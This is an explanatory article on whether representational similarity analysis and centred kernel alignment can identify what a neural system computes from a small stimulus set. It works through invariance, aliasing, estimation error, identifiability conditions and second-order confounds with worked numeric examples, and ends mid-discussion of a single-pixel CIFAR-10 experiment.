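# Can representational similarity analysis identify what a system computes from a small set of stimuli?

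## Similarity matrices and what it means to identify a function

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems that process information, such as two artificial neural networks, or a network and an area of the brain. An experimenter presents the same inputs to both systems, records their internal responses, and works out which inputs evoke similar responses in each system and which evoke different ones. The more closely the two patterns of similarity agree, the higher the RSA score. Neuroscientists use RSA to test models of vision, hearing and language against brain recordings, and machine-learning researchers use it and related methods to compare networks.

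Such a comparison usually uses a few dozen or a few hundred inputs. But the systems can respond to an unlimited number, and researchers often want to draw conclusions about what the systems compute in general. Whether a score can support those conclusions depends on how the method works and what it leaves out.

### Why compare similarities instead of responses

Brains cannot be compared by the most direct method, which is to pair off the units of two systems and check whether paired units respond alike. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) pointed out that individuals have different numbers of neurons, so no neuron-to-neuron match exists even within a species. Their study also had to compare two kinds of measurement. The monkey data came from electrodes that recorded single neurons from outside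 the cell, and the human data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue.

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed RSA in the same year to get round this problem. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) set out to connect three branches of neuroscience: measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. RSA compares tables of the dissimilarities between responses, rather than the responses themselves. Each table has one row and one column per stimulus, whatever the system, so a table from 674 monkey neurons can be compared directly with one from 316 human voxels, or with one from people's judgements of how alike two pictures look. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Dujmović,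 Bowers and colleagues, in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe RSA as a search for a second-order isomorphism, an older term for a match between two sets of relations.

### The procedure, on four pictures

RSA starts with a stimulus set, the N inputs that both systems receive. These can be images, sentences, sounds or, for a language model, concepts named in a prompt. The experimenter records each system's responses in a response matrix with N rows, one per stimulus, and p columns, one per unit (a neuron, a voxel or an artificial unit). Each row is the system's response pattern to one stimulus and can be treated as a point in a space with p axes.

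The next step is to measure the distance between every pair of points. N stimuli make N(N−1)/2 pairs, and their distances fill an N-by-N table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), which is symmetric and has zeros down its diagonal. The experimenter has to choose which distance to use, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists three popular ones: the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance; the Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean distance after rescaling to even out the noise; and the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns. The correlation distance does not depend on how strongly the units respond overall. A drawback, which Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte point out in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, is that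 it can be large for two weak patterns that noise makes hard to tell apart.

The experimenter then lists the distances above the diagonal of each RDM in the same order. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances by size, because there is seldom good reason to expect distances in a model to be linearly related to distances in fMRI patterns. Spearman's coefficient is a common choice, but they prefer Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> when some models predict many tied distances, since the other coefficients are more likely to favour a simplified model with ties over the true one.

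Suppose system A has two units and system B has three, and both are shown pictures of a dog, a cat, a car and a cup. A's responses, in that order, are (5, 1), (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 2). B's are (3, 0, 1), (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The six squared Euclidean distances in each system, with their ranks (which squaring does not change), are as follows.

| Pair | A: squared distance | A: rank | B: squared distance | B: rank |
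|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car–cup | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| cat–cup | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| dog–cup | 17 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| cat–car | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| dog–car | 25 | 6 | 19 | 6 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the cup's distances to the car and the cat. The cup is closer to the car in A and closer to the cat in B. Spearman's formula for m pairs without ties is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m²−1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here m is 6 and Σd² is 2, so the RSA score is 0.94. Kendall's coefficient for the same rankings is 0.87.

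To test whether a score exceeds chance, researchers usually shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high. Four stimuli allow only 24 labellings, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04. Larger sets lower this minimum, but a significant result still shows only that the two matrices are related, not why.

### Similarity matrices and CKA

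Many studies work with similarities instead of distances. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) holds the inner product of each pair of response patterns, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If X is the response matrix, the RSM is K = XXᵀ. The RSM determines the Euclidean RDM, because the squared distance between patterns i and j equals K<sub>ii</sub> + K<sub>jj</sub> − 2K<sub>ij</sub>.

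Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two similarity matrices in one step. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks, mostly in its linear form:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

X and Y are the two systems' response matrices for the same stimuli, with each column shifted to average zero. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖<sub>F</sub>, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is computed from YᵀX, which holds the inner product of every unit in one system with every unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it also equals the sum, over all pairs of stimuli, of the products of matching entries in the centred similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is therefore the cosine of the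 angle between these two matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and it runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.95 for the four pictures.

*System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to a version of RSA that corrects for correlations among the entries of an RDM. RSA with a rank correlation can still give different results from CKA, because it uses only the order of the similarities, while CKA uses their sizes.

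Both measures avoid matching units, but they also ignore some differences. Swapping two units, rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, or doubling every response changes neither linear CKA nor an RSA score built on Euclidean distances. Correlation distance is unchanged by fewer rotations, because it subtracts the average across units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) that two sets of response patterns have the same RSM exactly when some rotation or reflection turns one set into the other. Ignoring rotations is reasonable for neural networks, since the next layer can undo a rotation by rotating its own weights.

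The next layer could undo a stretch or a shear just as well, but a measure that ignores those too ignores too much. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two representations whose response patterns to the N stimuli are linearly independent. A system with at least N units will often meet that condition. With 92 pictures and 674 neurons, such a measure could easily return the same value whatever the neurons did.

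### What people hope to infer

According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), researchers measure similarity to validate one system as a model of another or to find where the two differ. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, for instance, found that monkey and human responses fell into matching clusters (animate and inanimate things, with faces and bodies as subgroups) and suggested that the two species may share a code. Such conclusions can include claims about the function a system computes, the features it relies on, and its architecture or algorithm, and each claim needs its own evidence.

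The function a system computes is the mapping from every possible input to its output, or to the internal response under study. Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that the most rigorous account of a sensory area is a model that predicts its neurons' responses to arbitrary stimuli. They recommend starting with RDMs, a more abstract description, because such models are hard to find and test with limited data.

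It matters whether "function" means the internal response or the final output. Two networks can have identical hidden-layer responses and give opposite answers, because the weights that read out the layer differ. Being clear about what "function" means also helps reconcile recent results that seem to conflict. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found experimentally that the probability of two systems being functionally similar approached 1 as their representational similarity approached 1. Yet *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide network can, in some cases, come arbitrarily close to perfect similarity with a reference network that computes an entirely different function. The experiments judged function by a ratio of task accuracies, while the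 proof concerns the whole mapping from input to output. A high similarity score is better evidence that two systems are similar by the accuracy measure than that they compute the same mapping.

A claim about features concerns the stimulus properties that the responses depend on, such as shape, texture, pitch or word meaning. Anyone who knew the full function could work these out by varying one property at a time, but the stimuli in a small set seldom differ in only one property.

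Claims about architecture or algorithm go further than claims about function. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared nineteen trained networks with human auditory cortex, mainly using regression but also RSA. They concluded that some training tasks and architectures yield better brain predictions than others. That is a fair conclusion about those nineteen networks, but it does not show that the brain uses the same algorithm as the network that predicts it best. Bubble sort and merge sort return the same ordered list for every input but take different steps, so even complete knowledge of a function does not determine which algorithm computes it.

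A function f is identifiable within a class F of candidate functions if no other function in F would give the same measurements. For similarity matrices, this means that no g in F other than f satisfies M<sub>S</sub>(g) = M<sub>S</sub>(f), where M<sub>S</sub>(f) is the similarity matrix that f produces on a stimulus set S. Rotating or reflecting a representation leaves its similarity matrix unchanged, so the matrix can identify f only up to a rotation or reflection, at best.

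A narrow class of candidates can make identification easy. Suppose every candidate is linear, meaning that it multiplies a stimulus, a vector of d numbers, by a fixed matrix W. If the columns of a matrix S are d linearly independent stimuli, then S is invertible, and the RSM K = SᵀWᵀWS gives WᵀW = (S⁻¹)ᵀKS⁻¹. This determines W up to a rotation or reflection, and therefore determines the similarity between the responses to any two inputs, including untested ones. Fifty linearly independent stimuli would be enough to identify a linear system with fifty input dimensions in this sense, but without the assumption of linearity, many candidates would still fit the same RSM.

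### How small stimulus sets are

The 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans used 92 images of isolated objects, which make 4,186 pairs. Tuckute and colleagues used two fMRI datasets of responses to the same 165 two-second natural sounds. Language studies use sets of a similar size. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026), for example, used RSA to compare small language models with brain responses to 243 sentences. The smallest sets come from work on language models alone. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) examined at most twelve concepts at a time, such as the months or the hours on a clock, and compared each model's RDM with a template for the expected shape. Its set of seven weekdays gives 21 pairs.

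These stimulus sets provide less independent data than the number of pairs suggests. All 4,186 distances in the object study come from 92 response patterns, so an error in one pattern affects 91 distances.

Parra's results show that conclusions about which training makes a network resemble the brain can depend on the stimulus set. On the 243 sentences, models trained on simple English stories reached an RSA score of 0.14, while models trained on computer code peaked at 0.07 or below, no better than untrained networks. On a companion set of 384 sentences from the same fMRI project, models trained on machine code scored highest.

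### Invariance, aliasing and estimation error

A score can mislead about function for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An invariance is a change to the responses that a measure ignores by construction. Multiplying all of A's responses by ten leaves its RSA score with B at 0.94, and this scaling would not change the score even with a million stimuli. A score can mislead about function whenever the changes the measure ignores differ from those that preserve the function. This mismatch can also lower a score. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth construct neural codes that support the same tasks equally well but have different RSMs.

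Aliasing occurs when two different functions give the same or nearly the same similarity matrix on the tested stimuli but differ on others. For example, a system C might respond to the dog, the cat, the car and the cup exactly as A does, but respond to a horse as A responds to a car. A and C have identical similarity matrices for the four pictures, so detecting the difference would require adding a picture such as the horse.

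Estimation error is the gap between the matrix an experimenter computes and the one that complete, noiseless recordings would give. In Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte's example, a study might record 100 neurons out of many millions. In the toy systems, an experimenter who could record only the first of B's three units would get a score of 0.79 with A instead of 0.94, and one who could record only the third would get 0.06. More units and repeated measurements shrink this error, and corrected formulas deal with the bias of plain CKA when stimuli are few. None of these would help to tell A from C, which takes a new stimulus.

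## How a finite set of inputs hides the difference between functions

System C matched system A on four pictures and differed from it on a horse. The same problem arises with any set of stimuli, however large, that leaves some input untested. There is always another function that gives the same similarity matrix on the tested inputs and responds differently to an untested one. How much this matters depends on which functions are serious candidates for what the system computes.

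### The kernel, and the part of it that RSA measures

A system that maps each input x to a response f(x) also gives every pair of possible inputs a similarity, the inner product of the two responses:

$$k_f(x,x')=f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

This function of two inputs is the system's kernel. An RSM is a table of the kernel's values on N chosen inputs. For 92 pictures, the table holds 4,278 distinct numbers, but the kernel has a value for every possible pair of pictures. Researchers can run an artificial network as often as they like, but they still cannot test every input in most input spaces, such as natural images, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Centered Kernel Distance*.

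If two systems f and g have identical RSMs on the stimuli x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>N</sub>, their responses to those stimuli differ only by a rotation or reflection (an orthogonal transformation). The proof starts with any weighted sum of f's responses, Σa<sub>i</sub>f(x<sub>i</sub>). Its squared length is ΣΣa<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>f(x<sub>i</sub>)·f(x<sub>j</sub>), which depends only on the weights and the RSM, so the same weights applied to g's responses give a vector of the same length. The map that sends each sum Σa<sub>i</sub>f(x<sub>i</sub>) to Σa<sub>i</sub>g(x<sub>i</sub>) is therefore linear and preserves all lengths, which makes it an orthogonal transformation. (If one system has fewer units, we can add units that always respond with zero.) So there is an orthogonal matrix O such that g(x<sub>i</sub>) = Of(x<sub>i</sub>) for every tested stimulus.

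The proof uses only the tested stimuli. At any other input, g(x) could be any vector without changing the RSM. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth explain what follows for a network before and after a change to its code, and the same logic holds for any two systems. If the RSMs differ on some finite set, the full kernels differ too, but the full kernels may also differ when the RSMs are equal, because the choice of test stimuli can hide a difference.

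In noiseless recordings, any RSA score below 1 proves that two kernels differ, so four pictures are enough to show that systems A and B, which score 0.94, have different kernels. Nobody expects a network's kernel to equal a brain area's exactly, so researchers usually want to know whether two kernels are close, or which of several models comes closest. A small stimulus set can mislead them by making distant kernels look close or close kernels look distant.

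If two systems have the same RSM, the best linear readout of any target gives the same outputs for both on the N tested stimuli. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) studies such readouts, which add up a system's unit responses with weights w to approximate a target value for each stimulus. Let X be the response matrix, with its columns centred, and let z list the targets. Under a simple penalty on large weights, the best w is proportional to Xᵀz. The readout's outputs Xw are therefore proportional to XXᵀz, which depends on the responses only through the RSM. Harvey and colleagues also show that when the RSMs differ, the squared difference between the two readouts, averaged over random, uncorrelated targets, equals the squared Frobenius distance between the suitably scaled RSMs.

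The RSM alone is therefore enough to support a claim about what a linear decoder could extract from the responses to those 92 pictures. But predicting the decoder's output for a new picture requires the kernel's values between that picture and the tested ones, which the RSM does not contain.

### Two frequencies on a circle

Let the inputs be directions θ on a circle, and let a system have two units that respond with cos(mθ) and sin(mθ), where the frequency m is a whole number. Its kernel is

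$$k_m(\theta,\theta')=\cos(m\theta)\cos(m\theta')+\sin(m\theta)\sin(m\theta')=\cos\big(m(\theta-\theta')\big)$$

The table gives the inner product between the response to 0° and the response to each of eight directions, for a system with frequency 1 and a system with frequency 5.

| Direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
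| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Five times 90° is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°. Multiplying 0°, 180° or 270° by five also leaves the direction unchanged. An experimenter who tests only these four angles therefore records identical responses from the two systems and computes identical RSMs. If 45° is added, the inner products between its response and the other four have opposite signs in the two systems.

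Aliasing of this kind can make an experimenter choose the wrong model. Suppose the system with frequency 1 is a brain area, and an experimenter compares two models of it. Model P has frequency 5. Model Q is nearly right, with units that respond as cos θ and 0.8 sin θ. On the four directions, linear CKA with the brain area is 1.00 for P and 0.98 for Q, so the experimenter would choose P. Adding the four directions halfway between them lowers P's score to 0, while Q's stays at 0.98.

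A readout that copies the first unit fails in the same way. It gives 1, 0, −1 and 0 on the four tested directions in both systems, as equal RSMs require, but at 45° it gives 0.71 in one system and −0.71 in the other.

Signal engineers call this problem aliasing. When a recorder samples a sound at regular intervals, a high tone and a lower one can produce identical samples. A wheel on film can seem to turn slowly backwards for the same reason. Similarly, if N stimuli are equally spaced around a circle, functions with frequencies m and m + N give the same responses to all of them.

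Frequencies that produce different responses can still have the same RSM. The cosine of an angle does not change when the angle changes sign, so frequency N − m also has the same RSM as frequency m. With four stimuli, all odd frequencies share one RSM. An experimenter who could match the two systems' units one to one would see that frequencies 1 and 3 go round the circle in opposite directions, but still could not distinguish 1 from 5.

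Under the sampling theorem of signal processing, regular samples determine a signal completely if all its frequencies lie below half the sampling rate. Similarly, N equally spaced directions give a different RSM for each whole-number frequency from 0 to N/2, so ten directions are enough if the experimenter knows that the frequency is at most 5. The placement of the stimuli matters as well as their number. Five equally spaced directions separate frequency 1 from frequency 5, but six do not, because 6 − 5 = 1.

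Uneven spacing removes exact aliasing, but different frequencies can still give nearly equal inner products. Two directions one radian (about 57°) apart have a different inner product for every whole-number frequency, because π is irrational, so in principle the inner product would identify the frequency. But it is 0.540 for frequency 1 and 0.525 for frequency 45, and the values for frequencies 1 and 711 differ by only 0.00005, so even slight noise would hide such differences.

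Audio engineers can prevent aliasing by filtering out high frequencies before sampling. Because neuroscientists cannot filter a brain area's response function before showing pictures, they can only assume a limit on how fast the candidate functions vary.

Symmetry in the stimulus set can also hide a difference. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth study a code for direction with four units whose preferred directions are 90° apart. Each unit responds with the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or with zero if that cosine is negative. The preferred directions can be rotated together by any offset φ. For the stimuli 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the responses to neighbouring stimuli have an inner product of sin φ cos φ, which is 0.43 for offsets of both 30° and 60°. The other entries of the RSM do not depend on the offset, so the two codes have identical RSMs. But the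 responses to stimuli at 0° and 75° have an inner product of 0.61 with the 30° offset and 0.48 with the 60° offset. The RSM for the original four stimuli misses this difference because the two codes are mirror images of each other and the same reflection maps the set of four stimuli onto itself.

Approximate agreement can also mislead. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems with different kernels, one depending on the straight-line distance between inputs and the other on the angle between them. The two similarity matrices correlated highly for a set of birds and bicycles, where distance and angle happened to be correlated, and weakly for a set of dogs and aeroplanes, where they were not.

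### Counting the functions that remain

The circle example compared a few chosen functions, but when the inputs are strings of bits, we can count every possible function. For example, a system with two input bits and one output unit that responds with 0 or 1 could compute OR, XOR or NOR. OR responds with 1 if at least one bit is 1, XOR if exactly one is, and NOR if neither is.

| Input | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
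|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OR and XOR give the same outputs for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, and so the same similarity matrix. They differ only on 11, which evokes the same response as 01 and 10 under OR, and the same response as 00 under XOR.

There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, and a function can give each input one of two outputs, so there are 2<sup>2ⁿ</sup> functions. Testing N inputs fixes N of the outputs and leaves the others free, so 2<sup>2ⁿ−N</sup> functions share each pattern of outputs on the tested inputs. That is 2 functions for two bits and three tests, and 2<sup>924</sup>, a number with 279 digits, for ten bits and a hundred tests.

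Those hundred tests exclude all but one in 2<sup>100</sup> of the possible functions. But on any particular untested input, exactly half of the remaining functions output 0 and half output 1. Inferring the output for an untested input from the tests therefore requires assumptions that favor some candidate functions over others.

OR and NOR look alike because of an invariance rather than aliasing. NOR flips the output of OR on every input. An RDM for this single unit holds the differences |f(x) − f(x′)|, which stay the same when every output is flipped, so OR and NOR have the same RDM even when the experimenter tests all four inputs. This invariance doubles the count, so 2<sup>2ⁿ−N+1</sup> functions share each RDM, and two remain when N reaches 2ⁿ. The plain RSM separates OR from NOR because the response to 00 has an inner product of 0 with itself under OR and 1 under NOR. Centring removes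 that difference, so CKA cannot separate them either.

### What random stimuli can rule out

In these counts, two functions that differ on one input in a million are as distinct as two that differ on half of all inputs. For many purposes the larger difference matters far more, and random sampling is good at detecting it. If two functions differ on a fraction p of some population of inputs, the probability that N independent random draws include none of those inputs is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With 92 draws, that probability is less than 1% when p is 5%, but 40% when p is 1%.

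Xiong and colleagues prove a related result for their centred kernel distance, which is based on the squared difference between two systems' centred kernels, averaged over random pairs of inputs. The variance of their estimate of this average shrinks as the numbers of stimuli and recorded units grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. A moderate number of random stimuli can therefore give a good estimate of the average difference between two kernels, even for a domain as complex as natural images.

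Learning what a single unit computes is much harder. Xiong and colleagues cite the standard rate for estimating an unknown response function from M stimuli. The error falls in proportion to (1/M)<sup>2β/(2β+D)</sup>, where D is the input dimension and β measures smoothness. With β = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many stimuli in ten dimensions and 2,048 times as many in twenty. An experimenter can therefore know fairly accurately how far apart two systems are on average without knowing what either computes.

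The average describes only the population from which the stimuli were sampled. The 92 isolated objects in the comparison of monkeys and humans were not a random sample of what either species sees, so a high score on them does not limit the average difference over natural scenes. A small average difference can also hide a large difference on rare inputs. If two functions of ten bits differ on only one of the 1,024 possible inputs, a random sample of 100 distinct inputs will miss that input about 90% of the time.

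### When a few stimuli are enough

Aliasing disappears when the candidate functions are constrained enough that their responses to the tested stimuli determine their responses to all others. The simplest constraint is linearity, meaning that the responses are weighted sums of known features. Suppose the experimenter can describe each input x by a vector φ(x) of D numbers, and every candidate has the form f(x) = Wφ(x) for some unknown matrix W. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input.

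The kernel is then φ(x)ᵀAφ(x′), where A = WᵀW is a D-by-D matrix, so finding the kernel means finding A. Let Φ be the table with one row of features for each of the N stimuli. Without noise, the RSM is

$$K=\Phi A\Phi^{\top}$$

If the N feature vectors span the D-dimensional feature space, ΦᵀΦ has an inverse, and the matrix Φ⁺ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ satisfies Φ⁺Φ = I. Multiplying the RSM by Φ⁺ on the left and by its transpose on the right gives

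$$A=\Phi^{+}K(\Phi^{+})^{\top}$$

This fixes the kernel for every pair of inputs, tested or not. This requires at least D stimuli, and D are enough if their feature vectors are linearly independent. The linear systems described earlier are the special case in which the features are the raw input numbers.

If the feature vectors of the tested inputs do not span the feature space, some direction v is perpendicular to all of them. Adding any nonzero multiple of vᵀ to a row of W then changes none of the tested responses, but changes the response to any input whose features have a component along v.

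Whether a set of stimuli can distinguish OR from XOR depends on which stimuli it contains. Any two-bit function that gives 0 for input 00 is a weighted sum of three features: the first bit b<sub>1</sub>, the second bit b<sub>2</sub>, and their product b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub>. OR is b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub> and XOR is b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> − 2b<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub>. The product is zero for 00, 01 and 10, so those three stimuli don't determine its weight and can't distinguish the two functions. The stimuli 01, 10 and 11 determine all three weights, which is enough to distinguish OR from XOR.

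Stronger assumptions reduce the number of stimuli needed. An arbitrary function of ten bits has 1,024 free values. But if the output is a weighted sum of a constant, the single bits and the products of pairs of bits, it depends on only 56 features, so 56 well-chosen inputs determine the kernel.

All candidates must have the same features. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that having recorded responses that span the space of possible responses is not enough. They give a sufficient condition, which is that each system's response to a new input is a weighted sum of its responses to the tested inputs, with the same weights for both systems. Linear systems with shared, spanned features meet this condition because the weights can be calculated from the features alone. The two systems on the circle don't meet it, even though the responses to 0° and 90° span the whole two-dimensional response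 space for both. The response to 45° is 0.71 times the sum of those two responses at frequency 1, but −0.71 times the sum at frequency 5.

The features cos θ and sin θ describe the system with frequency 1 but not the one with frequency 5. To cover every frequency up to 5, the experimenter needs eleven features: a constant, plus a cosine and a sine for each frequency from 1 to 5. The responses to any eleven different directions then determine the kernel for any weighting of these features. Someone who assumed only cos θ and sin θ would need just two directions, but would be wrong about a system with frequency 5, and the responses at 0° and 90° would not reveal the error.

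Using more than D stimuli can reveal a wrong assumption about the features, because the equation K = ΦAΦᵀ then has more known numbers than unknowns. A poor fit shows that the responses are not linear in the assumed features. A good fit supports the assumption only for the stimuli tested. For example, the responses to the four directions on the circle fit cos θ and sin θ perfectly even when the frequency is 5.

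The guarantee also depends on accurate inner products. The directions 0° and 1° span the two features cos θ and sin θ, as 0° and 90° do, but they are so nearly parallel that solving for A can magnify an error in the RSM about 6,600 times. With 0° and 90°, the error does not grow. If the experimenter has Euclidean distances instead of inner products, at least D + 1 stimuli are necessary, because distances depend only on differences between feature vectors, and those differences have to span the space.

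One stimulus set used in practice has 92 pictures, which can span at most 92 features. A model that is linear in the pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image would require 10,000 pictures. To argue from these conditions that 92 pictures fix a brain area's kernel, a researcher would have to show that the area's responses are linear in no more than 92 features, and know what those features are.

### Rank correlations lose the guarantee

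The order of the distances alone does not determine A, even when the features span the space and there is no noise. Suppose the inputs have two features, b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>, and a system has two units that respond with 2b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>. A second system responds with 10b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>. The exact distances between the responses to the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to determine A. The three squared distances are 4, 1 and 5 in the first system and 100, 1 and 101 in the second. Their order is the same, so an RSA score based on ranks is a perfect 1.

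The untested input (0, 3) shows that the systems differ. In the first system, it is farther from (0, 0) than (1, 0) is, with squared distances of 9 and 4. In the second, it is nearer, with squared distances of 9 and 100. Pearson's correlation does detect a difference between the two RDMs, since it is 0.97 rather than 1 for the three tested pairs.

If no two distances are exactly equal, every response pattern can move slightly without changing the order of the distances. Multidimensional scaling reconstructs the positions of points from their dissimilarities, and *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) compares what can be recovered from exact distances and from their order. Exact distances fix a set of points up to a rigid movement, but comparisons between distances can at best fix the points up to a rigid movement and a change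 of scale, and only in the limit as the number of points goes to infinity.

In *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, Arias-Castro (2015) proved how fast the reconstruction approaches this limit as the points fill a region more densely. Given the order of all the distances, the error in the reconstructed positions shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap the points leave in the region. Halving that gap takes roughly 2<sup>D</sup> times as many points in D dimensions, or about a thousand times as many when D is 10. These results concern only the positions of the tested points, so an experimenter would still need an assumption, such as linearity in known features, to draw conclusions about untested inputs.

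With the rank correlation that Nili and colleagues recommend, a perfect score no longer implies that the RDMs are equal or even proportional on the tested stimuli.

### Smooth functions and small domains

A weaker assumption than linearity is that similar inputs evoke similar responses. Suppose that each system's response changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and that the two RSMs are equal. A rotation or reflection then aligns the two systems' responses to the tested inputs. If a new input is at distance r from the nearest tested input, each system's response to it differs by at most Lr from its response to that tested input. After alignment, the two systems' responses to the new input therefore differ by at most 2Lr.

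On the circle, with L = 1 per radian, 63 equally spaced directions keep the difference below 0.1. The smoothness assumption also excludes a frequency of 5, whose responses change five times as fast as it allows. The number of stimuli needed to cover a space this densely grows exponentially with its dimension, so smoothness alone does not make a set of 92 photographs sufficient.

Sampling hides no difference between functions if the stimuli include every input in the domain. This is possible for the two-bit functions, and for a network that adds two numbers modulo 100, which has 10,000 possible inputs. It can also be possible for small sets of concepts, as in David and Fomin's matrix, which covers all seven weekdays for a fixed prompt. But if the claim is about how a language model represents weekdays in any sentence, the domain is every sentence that mentions a weekday, and seven prompts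 are a small sample.

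## Different features that vary together across the stimuli

Two systems can respond to different features of the same stimuli and still get a high RSA score if stimuli that are alike in one feature also tend to be alike in the other. The two similarity matrices then agree closely, though seldom as exactly as those for frequencies 1 and 5 on the circle. Many features of photographs, sentences and recorded sounds vary together, so this approximate form of aliasing is probably far more common than the exact form.

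Suppose the stimuli are patches of light that mix red and green. One system encodes the amounts of red and green. Another encodes only hue, the ratio of red to green. We can plot each patch as a point, with red on one axis and green on the other. The first system's RDM depends on the straight-line distances between points, and the hue system's RDM depends on the angles between them as seen from the origin.

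An experimenter tests both systems on four patches at (1, 0), (0.9, 0.3), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.9), and then on a second set at (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3).

| Patches | First set: squared distance | First set: angle | Second set: squared distance | Second set: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 18° | 4 | 0° |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 18° | 4 | 0° |
| 2 and 4 | 0.72 | 53° | 18 | 90° |
| 1 and 4 | 1.30 | 72° | 10 | 90° |
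| 2 and 3 | 1.30 | 72° | 10 | 90° |
| 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 90° | 2 | 90° |

In the first set, the six pairs have the same order by distance as by angle, ties included, so the RSA score is 1. In the second set, the rank correlation falls to 0.43.

The patches in the first set are almost equally bright. Two points at the same distance r from the origin, separated by an angle θ, are 2r sin(θ/2) apart, so the distance between them increases with the angle. In the second set, brightness varies threefold, so dim red is farther from bright red in amounts of light than it is from dim green, even though the two reds have the same hue.

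Adding more patches of equal brightness would not reveal the difference between the systems. The formula holds for every pair of such patches, so the score would still be 1 with a million of them. To reveal the difference, the experimenter has to vary brightness separately from hue.

Dujmović and colleagues call a feature that misleads in this way a second-order confound. An ordinary confound predicts the category of a stimulus, as a blue background might predict "ship". A second-order confound also reproduces the pattern of distances between stimuli, so stimuli that differ a lot in one feature differ a lot in the other. In their illustration, one system responds to how surfaces reflect light and another to overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the two systems would have similar RDMs for a set of such objects.

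### Networks that read a single pixel

The example of the coloured patches works the same way as the simulation with birds, bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes. The simulation used two datasets, each with 100 points in a plane, fifty from each of two clusters. The clusters for birds and bicycles were centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart and separated by an angle of 76° at the origin. The clusters for dogs and aeroplanes were centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but in the same direction from the origin. The distance-based system used a radial-basis kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), and the angle-based system used a cosine kernel.

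Dujmović and colleagues use this simulation to define two effects. In a mimic effect, systems that transform their inputs in very different ways have similar representational geometries. In a modulation effect, the score for the same two systems changes with the choice of stimuli. A modulation effect can reveal a mimic effect, but only if the experimenter tries a second set of stimuli.

A plane and two hand-picked kernels differ greatly from real images, so their second study used VGG-16, an image-classifying network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network learned to classify the original photographs. For the others, the researchers changed one pixel in every photograph, and the pixel's location revealed the category.

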